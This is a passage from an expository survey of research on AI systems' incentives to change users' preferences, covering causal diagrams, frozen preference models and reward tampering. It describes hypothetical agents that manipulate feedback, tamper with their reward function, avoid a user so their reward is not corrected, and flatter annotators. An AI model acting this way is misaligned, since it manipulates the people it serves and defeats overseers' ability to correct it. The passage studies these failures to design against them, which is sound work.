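"Admits" means that at least one full model with those arrows has the incentive. If there is no such path, then either the decision cannot affect $X$, so $X_d$ is the same as $X$, or $X$ cannot affect the utility, so replacing $X$ by $X_d$ makes no difference. If there is a path, Carey builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the node before it, and every other node is 0. The best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility falls to 0, so the incentive exists.

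### The recommendation diagram

In the diagram that Carey and colleagues draw for a social media feed, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the number of clicks over some period. The user starts with certain opinions, the posts alter them, and the clicks depend on the altered opinions as well as on the posts. One path runs straight from posts to clicks, because people click on posts that interest them. Another path is

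$$\text{posts shown}\to\text{influenced opinions}\to\text{clicks},$$

so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The paper suggests that a more emotional user, for example, may be easier to predict.

Designers have to remove one of the path's two arrows to break it. Carey and colleagues doubt that posts can be stopped from influencing opinions, so they remove the arrow from opinions to the score. Their redesigned feed is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, and the prediction comes from a separate model of the user's original opinions. Farquhar and colleagues call this a frozen preference model. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the score.

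This works only if the prediction does not reflect the opinion change. If the designers train the click model on long browsing sessions, it will learn that people who have just watched nine chess videos tend to click on a tenth, and its score for a plan of ten chess videos will include the clicks that come from the taste the first nine create. Carey and colleagues suggest a prediction model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on data in which each user saw only one post. For the invented reader, such a model would score ordinary items at 0.60 and shift items at 0.50 throughout, so the schedule that earned 862 real clicks would score 585, below the 600 for never shifting.

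Carey gives a later version of the design, which scores the feed by the clicks the user would have given after seeing posts that don't change opinions. The feed still has an incentive to raise these hypothetical clicks, and therefore to show people what they like. But nobody can observe these clicks, since the real user saw the real posts, and no experiment can recover them without further assumptions about how preferences change.

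### Four places to hold preferences fixed

The argument's last step is that a system has an incentive to change a person's preferences if doing so raises its score. This step depends on two arrows in the causal diagram, one from the system's choices to the person's preferences and one from those preferences to the score. The stationarity assumption does not remove the first arrow. Designers can make the assumption in at least four places, and their choice of place determines whether it removes the second.

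Pooling old and new clicks as evidence about the same preferences means treating those preferences as fixed. The resulting estimate is available to the system when it chooses, so the diagram has an arrow from the estimate to the decision. A better estimate helps the system choose well but does not change what it is scored on. Pooling therefore neither adds nor removes the causal path from the decision through preferences to the score.

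Designers may also make the assumption when they interpret live feedback, by writing $R$ for a score that really comes from $R_{\theta_t}$. This leaves the path

$$a_1\to\theta_2\to R_{\theta_2}(s_2,a_2)$$

intact, so the argument's last step applies in full. A horizon of one step removes the path if the person's preferences change only after she has responded. It does not remove it if an item works on her before she responds, as when a frightening headline makes her anxious enough to click on it.

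A frozen preference model replaces the score with $\sum_t R_{\hat\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)$, where $\hat\theta_0$ is the estimate from before deployment. This removes the direct arrow from current preferences to the score. In the recommendation diagram that is enough, because opinions affect nothing else that counts. Over many steps, though, preferences also affect the situations $s_t$ through what people do, and the path

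$$a_1\to\theta_2\to s_3\to R_{\hat\theta_0}(s_3,a_3)$$

may remain. Imagine a feed whose frozen model scores every item at 0.4 for a certain reader. She scrolls through twenty items a day now, and would scroll through thirty if she became a chess fan. The feed's daily score would rise from 8 to 12 if it made her one, although the model of her preferences never changes. To close this path as well, the designers would have to hold her scrolling at its original level when they compute the score. Path-specific objectives generalize this idea.

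Finally, the assumption may sit in the system's own forecast. A planner that predicts no change in preferences sees no benefit in causing one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a close relative of this case, in which an agent can alter the reward function that its designers installed. Let $\Theta_t$ be the installed reward function at time $t$. An ordinary agent maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ and may gain by altering later values of $\Theta$. A modified agent, following a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, uses its present reward function to evaluate all the future states it predicts. At time $k$ it maximizes

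$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where $m$ is the last step.

If this agent predicts that its later actions will follow a changed reward function, it can gain by preventing the change, because those actions would then serve its present reward function. The path is $A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3$, with $S_3$ scored under $\Theta_1$. If the agent instead plans as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions, no path runs through $\Theta_2$, and the agent has no incentive to alter or protect its reward function.

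Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between $-1$ and $+1$. The ordinary agent sets both rewards to $+1$ and collects everything. The agent that foresees changes to its reward function avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores such changes neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

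So a forecast of no change can make a system safer. But the proof assumes that the reward function is "private", meaning that it cannot directly affect the rest of the world. That may be reasonable for code, but a reader's tastes are not private, since they determine whether she opens the app at all. A planner that predicts her behaviour correctly would have to take them into account. To make the system safer, the forecast must therefore also leave out how changed preferences would affect her behaviour.

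The system must also use the forecast to select items. Many systems make no forecast of preferences. Q-learning, for example, stores a value for each action in each situation, counting later rewards, and picks the action with the highest value. Carey, crediting Paul Christiano, describes two ways to diagram the same Q-learning program. If the agent is the whole learner, which maximizes reward, the diagram allows an incentive to influence the future state of the environment. If the agent is only the part that looks up the highest stored value, the future state is a side effect. A feed that learned its values from live clicks over many days could rate a chess video highly because the video tends to create chess fans, even though no part of the program represents changes in anyone's preferences.

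Carey similarly distinguishes incentives, which depend on the real environment, from intent, which depends on the agent's beliefs about that environment. If a planner is certain that its choices won't affect preferences, it therefore cannot intend to change them, even if the incentive exists.

### Side effects of a frozen model

A frozen preference model neither rewards nor penalizes changing a person's preferences. In a comment on a post about these diagrams, Koen Holtman, a researcher who had developed similar designs, gives an example of what removing the reward achieves. A site plans a chain of five posts, and the user either clicks through to the next post or leaves. She clicks on a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but once she has read it, she clicks on every further panda post.

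With live feedback, five panda posts get an expected $0.4\times5=2$ clicks, and five cat posts get about 0.97. A frozen model assigns every panda post a click probability of 0.4, for an expected total of about 0.66, so the site shows cats and the user's interest in pandas never develops. If the probability for the first panda post is 0.6 instead, the frozen model predicts about 1.38 clicks for pandas. The site then shows pandas, and the user becomes a panda enthusiast just as reliably as if the change in her taste had counted towards the decision.

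Carey defines an impact incentive to cover such cases. Let $W$ be a variable, $\delta$ a measure of distance, and $\pi'$ a baseline policy. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves $W$ further than some threshold $c>0$ from where the baseline would have left it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi},W^{\pi'}\right)\right]>c .$$

The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is much easier to meet than the one for an instrumental control incentive. The decision must affect both $W$ and the utility, but $W$ need not lie on a path from the decision to the utility. With a frozen model, the recommendation diagram has no path from the user's opinions to the score, so it admits no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It still admits an impact incentive, because the posts affect both the user's opinions and the predicted clicks.

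How much this matters depends on whether preferences meet the condition that Farquhar and colleagues set for their method, that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They illustrate this condition with a safeguard that makes people type a full command before deleting their files, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop an intruder. As a counterexample, they suggest a user who, given her present outlook, finds radicalizing content the most interesting. A feed that faithfully serves that outlook would radicalize her.

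A penalty on distance from the baseline would give the system a reason to avoid such changes. But it would also add an arrow from her preferences to the score. Carey points out that this brings back an instrumental control incentive, now to keep her preferences near the baseline.

### Retraining reopens the path

Frozen models go stale, and the defence from slow drift relies on refreshing them. But once the designers retrain the model on later clicks, a new path appears:

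$$\text{items shown}\to\text{preferences}\to\text{later clicks}\to\text{retrained model}\to\text{later score}.$$

Suppose that each refresh measures the invented reader's current click probability exactly and that the planner maximizes its score over all 1,000 steps. A shift item still lowers the score by 0.1 at once, but its benefit of 0.002 per step begins only at the next refresh. If the designers refresh the model once, after step 500, each shift item shown before then adds a net $0.002\times500-0.1=0.9$ to the score. The planner shows 150 of them, enough to reach the ceiling, which raises its score by 135. If the designers refresh every 100 steps, the best plan shows 100 shift items in the first block and 50 in the second.

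| When designers refresh the model | Score of the best plan | Gain over never shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 600 | 0 |
| Once, after step 500 | 735 | 135 |
| Every 100 steps | 845 | 245 |
| Every step (live feedback) | 862 | 262 |

With only nine refreshes, the planner recovers more than nine tenths of the gain from live feedback. The refreshes keep the estimate accurate, but they also give the planner an incentive to shift preferences.

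The path matters only if something optimizes the score across a refresh. A planner that optimizes only up to the next refresh gains nothing by shifting her taste, since every shift item lowers its score until then. But a company may test several versions of a feed for six months, retraining each one monthly, and keep the version with the highest total score. That total includes scores from after each refresh, even if each month's training does not take them into account.

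Designers could break the path by taking the new data from people the system has not influenced. For example, they might give some readers a fixed baseline feed and retrain the model on those readers' clicks. The model would then follow changes that reach everyone, such as a new interest in an election, but not those caused by the optimized feed. This works to the extent that the readers with the baseline feed resemble the others. Everitt and colleagues describe a version for a single user, in which the system maximizes the reward function the user would have installed if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. But they note that the system may ignore a real correction from the user if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

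### Learning a reward function while acting

As refreshes become more frequent, training and use merge into one process, in which the system acts on what it has learned so far while still learning what the person wants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent may manipulate its own learning process, refuse to learn, or "learn" facts it already knows. It may even choose an action that is worse than some alternative under every reward function it considers possible.

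Suppose a feed assigns equal probability to a reader preferring chess or news. It will ask her once which she prefers, then use her answer as its reward function. A chess fan clicks on 60% of chess items, and a news fan clicks on 40% of news items. If her answer reports a taste she already has, the feed's expected click rate is 0.50 whenever it asks. But if she answers "chess" 80% of the time when asked just after a chess trailer, whatever she liked before, the expected score under the learned reward function is $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$, so the feed gains by showing the trailer first.

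The feed gains even if the trailer annoys her enough to lower the score by 0.01, whichever taste she has. It could have skipped the trailer and picked chess at random 80% of the time, and it would have scored 0.01 higher whether chess or news was the right objective. It shows the trailer anyway because the trailer changes which objective it will be scored on.

Armstrong and colleagues propose two properties to exclude this behaviour. A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to optimize. It is uninfluenceable if the agent learns the reward function only by learning facts about the environment. In the example, a taste the reader already had would be such a fact, but an answer the trailer produced would not.

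One design that Everitt and colleagues discuss achieves this by assuming stationarity in another way. It treats the person's true reward function as a fixed, hidden quantity, and everything she does as evidence about it. No arrow leads from the system's actions to the hidden quantity, so by definition the system cannot change its target. If the reader clicks on chess after a month of chess videos, a system with a correct account of how videos influence clicks will discount those clicks as evidence of what she originally liked. Under assumptions like those for the robot, such a system gains by influencing her feedback only if that makes the feedback more informative.

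Designers have to specify that account of how feedback arises in advance, because the system never observes the true reward function and so cannot learn from its own data how feedback relates to it. They usually assume that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want. Everitt and colleagues observe that this assumption does not describe feedback that the system has tampered with. A system that relied on it would treat the chess clicks as evidence of what she had always liked. An incentive to get more informative feedback can also be harmful, since the system might extract it by forceful interrogation.

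### What the criterion leaves open

When no path runs through preferences, the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on them, provided that it includes every relevant arrow. When there is a path, the incentive may be large, small or absent. The reader whose click probability can reach 0.90 and the one whose probability stops at 0.62 have the same diagram, but the system gains 262 clicks by shifting the first reader's preferences and about 19 by shifting the second's. Carey acknowledges that the criterion doesn't measure an incentive's strength, and that it is still unknown how often an incentive is present when the arrows allow it. Designers can use the diagram to find where incentives might exist, but they need data about particular people and content to estimate how much a system stands to gain.

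The criterion applies to one decision at a time, but a feed makes thousands, and an incentive at one step may depend on what the system does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens at 9–9. The system has an incentive to set the second dial to 9 only if it has set the first to 9. Similarly, showing celebrity news for a single day to build a taste for it helps the feed only if it keeps doing so and later exploits the new taste. Carey proves that designers can still use the criterion to rule out incentives by treating all the other decisions as chance nodes and checking for a path from the remaining one.

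### Influence without an incentive

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, the post on which Holtman commented, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that removing the incentive may leave the manipulation in place. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them equipment. A beginner who loses to a stronger player with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon decided the match, and buy it. To prevent this, the designers score each match by what the beginner would have bought if her ranking of the weapons had stayed as it was before the match.

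Suppose the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. She learns that swords are useful whichever opponent she meets. Only her ranking of the two swords differs between the matches, and resetting that ranking works as intended. The system predicts that she would buy the cheaper sword, so it gains nothing from the flashy one.

If the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, a beginner who loses to it also learns something about how to fight with one. In the system's data, her ranking of the weapons and her knowledge of how to use them always change together, so the data fit equally well whether players buy maces because they rank them higher or because they know how to use them. If the system adopts the explanation based on knowledge, resetting the ranking does not change its prediction, and it keeps matching beginners with mace-wielders just as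 it would without the safeguard.

More data would help separate the two explanations only if it included unusual players who learned about maces without ranking them higher. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then plan how to treat every player based on that one artist. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that the safeguard will tend either to fail or to make the system unpredictable wherever the protected variable shares information with unprotected ones.

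Carey and colleagues had already warned that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if other variables can act as proxies for it. One of them, replying to the post on the group's behalf, agreed that influence could remain as a side effect, especially where the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The group had added "instrumental" to "control incentive" to make this distinction clear. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger was greater than "side effect" suggests, since the system could learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The coauthor conceded that there might be subtleties here.

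Holtman defended the method but claimed less for it, preferring to say that it "suppresses" an incentive rather than removes it. Holtman thought the game's designers could add the player's knowledge to the diagram and reset that knowledge too, then do the same for any other channel they identified. Each addition would make the system less able to raise real purchases, and past some point choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

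The objection applies most directly to scores that reset some of a person's traits and leave others at their current values. A click model that uses only the item and the reader's original profile has no current traits for the system to exploit as proxies. But Holtman doubts that companies could build an accurate one. A single user's clicks are too few to reveal her original opinions, so designers would have to group similar users. That makes it hard to separate the opinions people brought to the site from those they formed there. Training on one post per user would avoid that problem, but it would discard most of the data and could make the recommendations much worse.

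## Decision models: whose preferences a fixed reward serves

Even a company with an accurate model of each reader's original opinions would have to decide whether to keep scoring its feed by those opinions after a reader changed her mind. A decision model with a single reward function hides this choice. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues give the person a separate reward function for each set of preferences she might develop, so designers must choose which one counts at each step.

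### A decision process with several reward functions

Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$ (the situations that can arise), a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function $R$. A Dynamic Reward MDP has one more part:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle .$$

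Here $\Theta$ is the set of preferences the person could come to have, and each $\theta$ has a reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probabilities of the next state and the next preferences together, so it covers both drift and induced shifts.

Any of these reward functions can score any step, including one at which the person had different preferences. People often make such judgments. For example, a man who has never gambled can have firm views about a future in which he gambles and enjoys it.

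The paper's main example is about a man named Bob and a system that, at each step, either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original outlook as soon as the system does nothing for a step. With his original outlook, Bob gives 10 to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to an exposure. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to a step in which the system does nothing and 100 to an exposure. The totals over three steps depend on which preferences do the scoring:

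| Policy | Original preferences | Conspiracy theorist's preferences | Preferences at each step | Preferences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never expose Bob | 30 | −300 | 30 | 30 |
| Always expose Bob | −300 | 300 | 100 | 300 |

No policy is optimal under both of Bob's reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is optimal for every reward function the person could come to have.

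Even if the state includes preferences, the designer must still choose which of Bob's preferences the reward serves. If the state is $(s,\theta)$, a single reward function can give 100 for exposing Bob when he is a conspiracy theorist and −100 when he is not. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with a well-defined best policy. These rewards score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Giving −100 in both cases would instead score every exposure by his original preferences.

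The paper proves that for any rule that scores whole histories of states, preferences and actions, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies, provided that its states record the full history. The notation can therefore express any answer to whose preferences count, without favouring one.

We can't answer the question from the numbers either. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once energized, she gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone. The states, transitions and rewards are the same as Bob's, so a formula that takes only these as input must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would be less sure about Diana.

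*Moral Change or Noise?* encounters the same difficulty in real data on people's moral choices. If a participant's later choices reflect more careful thought, a system should probably follow them, but it might be right to ignore other changes. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what caused the change, which can't be determined from the choices alone.

### What "maximize the reward" can mean

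An instruction to maximize the sum of $R$ is incomplete once $\theta$ can move, because $R$ needs a subscript. Three natural choices are

$$
\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{real-time}}&=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\\
U_{\text{initial}}&=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\\
U_{\text{final}}&=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The real-time objective formalizes live feedback. Carroll and colleagues match it to recommenders trained on clicks with reinforcement learning, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. A chatbot would have the same objective if its developers collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every turn and trained it to maximize the total rating over a conversation.

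Under this objective, always exposing Bob earns $-100+100(H-1)$ over $H$ steps, and never exposing him earns $10H$. Exposing him is worse over one step (−100 against 10) and two (0 against 20), but better over three (100 against 30) or more. At these longer horizons, the best policy turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one, although he would have rejected this at the start.

One possible defense of that outcome is that Bob ends up getting more of what he wants. The paper responds with an example in which the person would rather the system did nothing, both before and after it influences her. Before, she gives 5 to a step of inaction and 0 to a step of influence. Afterward, she gives 25 to inaction and 20 to further influence. Yet three steps of inaction total 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction total $0+20+25=45$.

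The defence therefore needs the extra premise that a score of 20 from one set of preferences represents as much value as a score of 20 from another. We can predict what a feed will do without this premise, because a click counts the same whatever preferences produced it, but we need it to conclude that the higher total is good for the reader.

A stronger original dislike would protect Bob only at shorter horizons. If he initially scored an exposure at −10,000, the real-time objective would still favour exposing him at any horizon of 113 steps or more. To prevent this at every horizon, his dislike would have to grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob may adjust his scores strategically in this way, the conspiracy theorist he would become may do so too, and the two would keep adjusting their scores against each other without end.

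The initial objective corresponds to a frozen preference model. On one reading, it describes the two-stage method of Leike and colleagues, in which designers learn a reward function from a user and then train a system to maximize it. It also fits methods that infer what someone wants from demonstrations, if giving the demonstrations doesn't change the person. If the designers learn Bob's preferences while he has his original outlook, the best policy is to leave him alone.

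The final objective scores the whole history by the preferences the person ends up with. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons. An annotator judges an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have changed her views, so an answer can score well by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Such training rewards the chatbot for swaying the annotator, who may not resemble the people who use it later. In Bob's case, the final objective favours exposure even when the horizon is a single step, because the conspiracy theorist he becomes gives exposure a reward of 100.

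These matches are loose, and the paper presents them as informal. Chatbot training resembles the final objective if a time step is one token (a word or part of a word). If a time step is one turn of a conversation, the same training optimizes only the next reply, so it is closer to the real-time objective with a horizon of one.

The matches also assume that the state reveals the person's current preferences, that everyone's preferences change according to the same rules, and that the training data cover the people the system will meet. When these assumptions fail, designers learn a mixture of judgments from different people at different times. Carroll and colleagues expect such mixtures to reward influencing people's preferences too, but they don't prove it.

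### Lock-in and the writer's curse

Under the initial objective, later changes in preferences cannot alter the reward function that scores the system. This seems cautious, but it makes the objective only as good as the preferences the designers happened to record. If they learn Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep exposing him to conspiracy content. If chance then returned him to his earlier outlook, the system would make him a conspiracy theorist again. That step would score 100 under the fixed reward function, even though Bob himself would now rate it at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

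Similarly, suppose a therapy chatbot's designers learn a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot maximizes the resulting score over many conversations, it will tend to encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Updating the model may not help, because if the designers ask Bob again while he is a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely say that he wants more of the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a generative model learns from its own output. In each round, a user's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of that output, and the process can end in one of several "lock-in basins".

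Bob's frozen score depends only on what the system shows him. When a score also depends on what the person does, the system may gain by preventing her preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person cares about the team's score and about delivering finished plates, but she comes to like whichever task she performs. If she delivers an onion, she will start to enjoy delivering onions and deliver fewer plates, which lowers the total reward under her original preferences. A robot rewarded according to those original preferences would therefore gain by blocking her from putting an onion in a pot, even when an onion would raise the team's score.

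Serving someone's original preferences can require changing them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and calls it the "writer's curse". In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it. The best policy under his original preferences is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, even though each further step as a poet scores −10 under the preferences he then has.

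That figure could be −1,000 without changing the assistant's plan, because the initial objective does not include it, so the loss measured by the real-time objective has no upper limit. It is less clear whether the assistant has wronged Derek, since he did say his ambition mattered more to him than happiness. Carroll and colleagues judge the outcome undesirable, but they acknowledge that such labels are normative and that readers may disagree.

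Another example from the paper has the same structure. A man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so each day scores −1 by his original preferences. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units and drinks two. His original preferences give that outcome 0, so frightening him scores higher under the initial objective. By his new preferences, which include the anxiety, each day scores −5. The gain under the initial objective arises because changing his preferences changes his behaviour, which changes the score, and a frozen model can leave this path open.

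### When a long enough horizon favours shifting

Bob's case illustrates a more general result about the real-time objective. Theorem 1 of the paper covers problems with finitely many states and actions that meet these conditions:

- The person has one of two sets of preferences, the original or the shifted.
- Nothing happens at random.
- The shift occurs only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach.
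- The shift is permanent.

Suppose that, over an endless run, some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step after the shift than any policy can earn without it. Then, by the theorem, every policy that is optimal under the real-time objective causes the shift when the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares a fixed loss with a growing gain. Reaching the shifted preferences takes a limited number of steps and can lose at most a fixed amount of reward, $C$. If the average reward per step is higher by $g$ afterwards, the gain over a horizon of $H$ steps is roughly $gH$, which eventually exceeds $C$ however small $g$ is. With a loss of 50 and a gain of 0.1 per step, shifting comes out ahead after about 500 steps.

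Drift is zero in every problem the theorem covers, because the person's preferences change only if the system takes the influencing action. The theorem thus generalizes what the click example showed for one reader, that a record of stable preferences does not rule out an incentive to influence them.

The theorem does not establish that a system could give real people preferences with a higher average reward. The effect can also occur when the theorem's conditions are not met. Bob's case does not meet them, because his preferences revert whenever the system does nothing, but the system can keep them shifted by continuing to expose him.

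### Longer and shorter horizons

Krueger and colleagues recommended short horizons as a way to avoid influence incentives, but Everitt, Farquhar and their colleagues gave examples in which a one-step horizon was enough to produce these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of the horizon.

Shortening the horizon can entirely remove kinds of influence that take time. If it takes ten steps to teach someone a complex idea or wear down an objection, a system that trains on episodes of fewer than ten steps never carries out the whole sequence.

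Other kinds of influence are possible immediately but take time to increase total reward. The system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist in one step, but doing so yields more total reward than leaving him alone only from the third step on. A short horizon therefore removes the system's incentive to influence him, but not its ability to do so.

A short horizon can also leave out the delayed harms of influence. The paper's example is clickbait, which attracts clicks now but leaves users disillusioned with the feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader clicks on news with probability 0.5 and on clickbait with probability 0.7, but after one clickbait item she clicks on everything with probability 0.2. A feed with a horizon of one shows clickbait, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait yields at most $0.7+9\times0.2=2.5$ expected clicks, compared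 with 5 for showing only news, so a feed with a horizon of ten would not start with clickbait.

Such a feed would still show clickbait at the tenth step, when it has no later clicks to lose, for a total of 5.2. If it planned a new ten steps ahead at every step, it would always have later clicks to lose and would keep showing news. Carroll and colleagues distinguish these two meanings of "horizon" (the length of an episode and the depth of planning) and find that the best policy sometimes depends on which one applies.

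In this example, a frozen model does worse than live feedback with a long horizon. It scores every clickbait item at 0.7, so ten of them total 7, against 5 for news, but the reader's actual clicks total 2.5. In the paper's own version, too, the initial objective favours clickbait at every step.

The best choice can change more than once as the horizon grows. In a problem that Carroll and colleagues built to show this, leaving preferences alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer with a horizon of 10 could therefore remove the incentive to influence preferences by shortening the horizon below 6 or lengthening it beyond 15.

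A real feed can influence users in many ways, each with its own thresholds. According to the paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to remove the incentive for clickbait might also be long enough for the system to learn to encourage addictive use. This example is hypothetical, and the paper gives no evidence that YouTube's system did this.

Designers may also be using a longer horizon than they think. A recommender can choose videos one at a time and still base each choice on how long it predicts the user will keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's 2016 system as an example.

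Each time the designers retrain such a predictor, it learns the long-run results of the current policy. Picking the video with the best prediction then improves on that policy. Alternating between these two steps is a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the best policy for the whole session, even though each choice looks short-sighted. According to the paper, real recommenders may fall short of this because their users change and the systems filter and rearrange the results.

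### Two definitions of an incentive to influence

The clickbait feed with a horizon of one gains nothing from the reader's disillusionment, which is a by-product of chasing the next click. A causal diagram of that single choice would show no instrumental control incentive on her later trust in the feed. Carroll and colleagues say that there is an incentive all the same, because they define the term by what optimal policies do to preferences. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ produces a different course of preferences from the one under a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$:

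$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi^*)\neq\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The paper's appendix gives an extreme example: an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The person's preferences don't affect the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive. But random actions may well change her preferences from what they would have been if the system had done nothing, and if they do, the definition is met. The definition is close to Carey's impact incentive, with inaction as the baseline.

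The causal definition also covers cases that the definition based on reward influence leaves out. Over two steps, the best real-time policy leaves Bob alone and earns 20, so his preferences follow their natural course and there is no incentive for reward influence. But if he had become a conspiracy theorist after the first step while the system still did nothing, the total would have been $10-100=-90$. Because the totals differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on his preferences, here to keep them as they are.

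The argument that assuming stationary preferences leads to an incentive to influence them concerns gains that come from changed preferences, so it needs the causal definition. The wider definition suits a designer who wants to know whether preferences will change at all. Carroll and colleagues adopt it because they doubt that by-products are generally harmless. Its drawback is that it groups a feed that changes a reader's mind by showing her a good argument with one that makes her a conspiracy theorist.

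### Eight candidate objectives

Since no choice of horizon removes every unwanted kind of influence, Carroll and colleagues look for an objective that handles changing preferences better. They compare eight objectives and work out the best policy under each one in their examples. In the table, Bob starts with his original outlook.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait |
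|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By preferences at each step | Exposes him | Leaves him alone | News until the last step |
| Final | By preferences at the end | Exposes him | Pushes him into poetry | News |
| Initial | By preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | By preferences expected under inaction | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
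| Constrained real-time | By preferences at each step, if their course matches that under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | By current preferences, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that designers select | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
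| Unambiguous desirability | By every set of preferences, compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Researchers have also tried the natural-shifts objective in simulations. It allows for preference changes that would have happened anyway, so it avoids some of the lock-in that the initial objective causes. But Derek would remain ambitious if nobody intervened, so the objective still pushes him into poetry. The privileged objective behaves well if the designers pick the right preferences, but picking them is the problem it was meant to solve.

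Two of the objectives do nothing objectionable to Bob, Derek or the reader. The constrained objective allows only policies under which preferences follow the same course as they would under inaction, so it also excludes any help that would improve someone's outlook. Unambiguous desirability permits influence, but only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ can expect when preferences $\theta$ score every step, the condition is

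$$V_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta .$$

Among the policies that pass, the designers choose one for which no other is better under some preferences and at least as good under the rest. Unlike the real-time objective, this rule does not require comparing scores between different sets of preferences. It can also allow real changes. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either choice.

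The rule usually permits much less. Under Bob's original preferences, exposing him scores 110 lower than doing nothing, so even a policy that exposed him 1% of the time would fail. For the same reason, Diana's trainer may never nudge her, and a trainer that never nudges anyone has little use. Each set of preferences added to $\Theta$ is another that can rule out a policy.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Their evidence is a few small problems they built by hand, with reward values they considered plausible. These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they do not show how often it would fail with real people or rule out a better objective.

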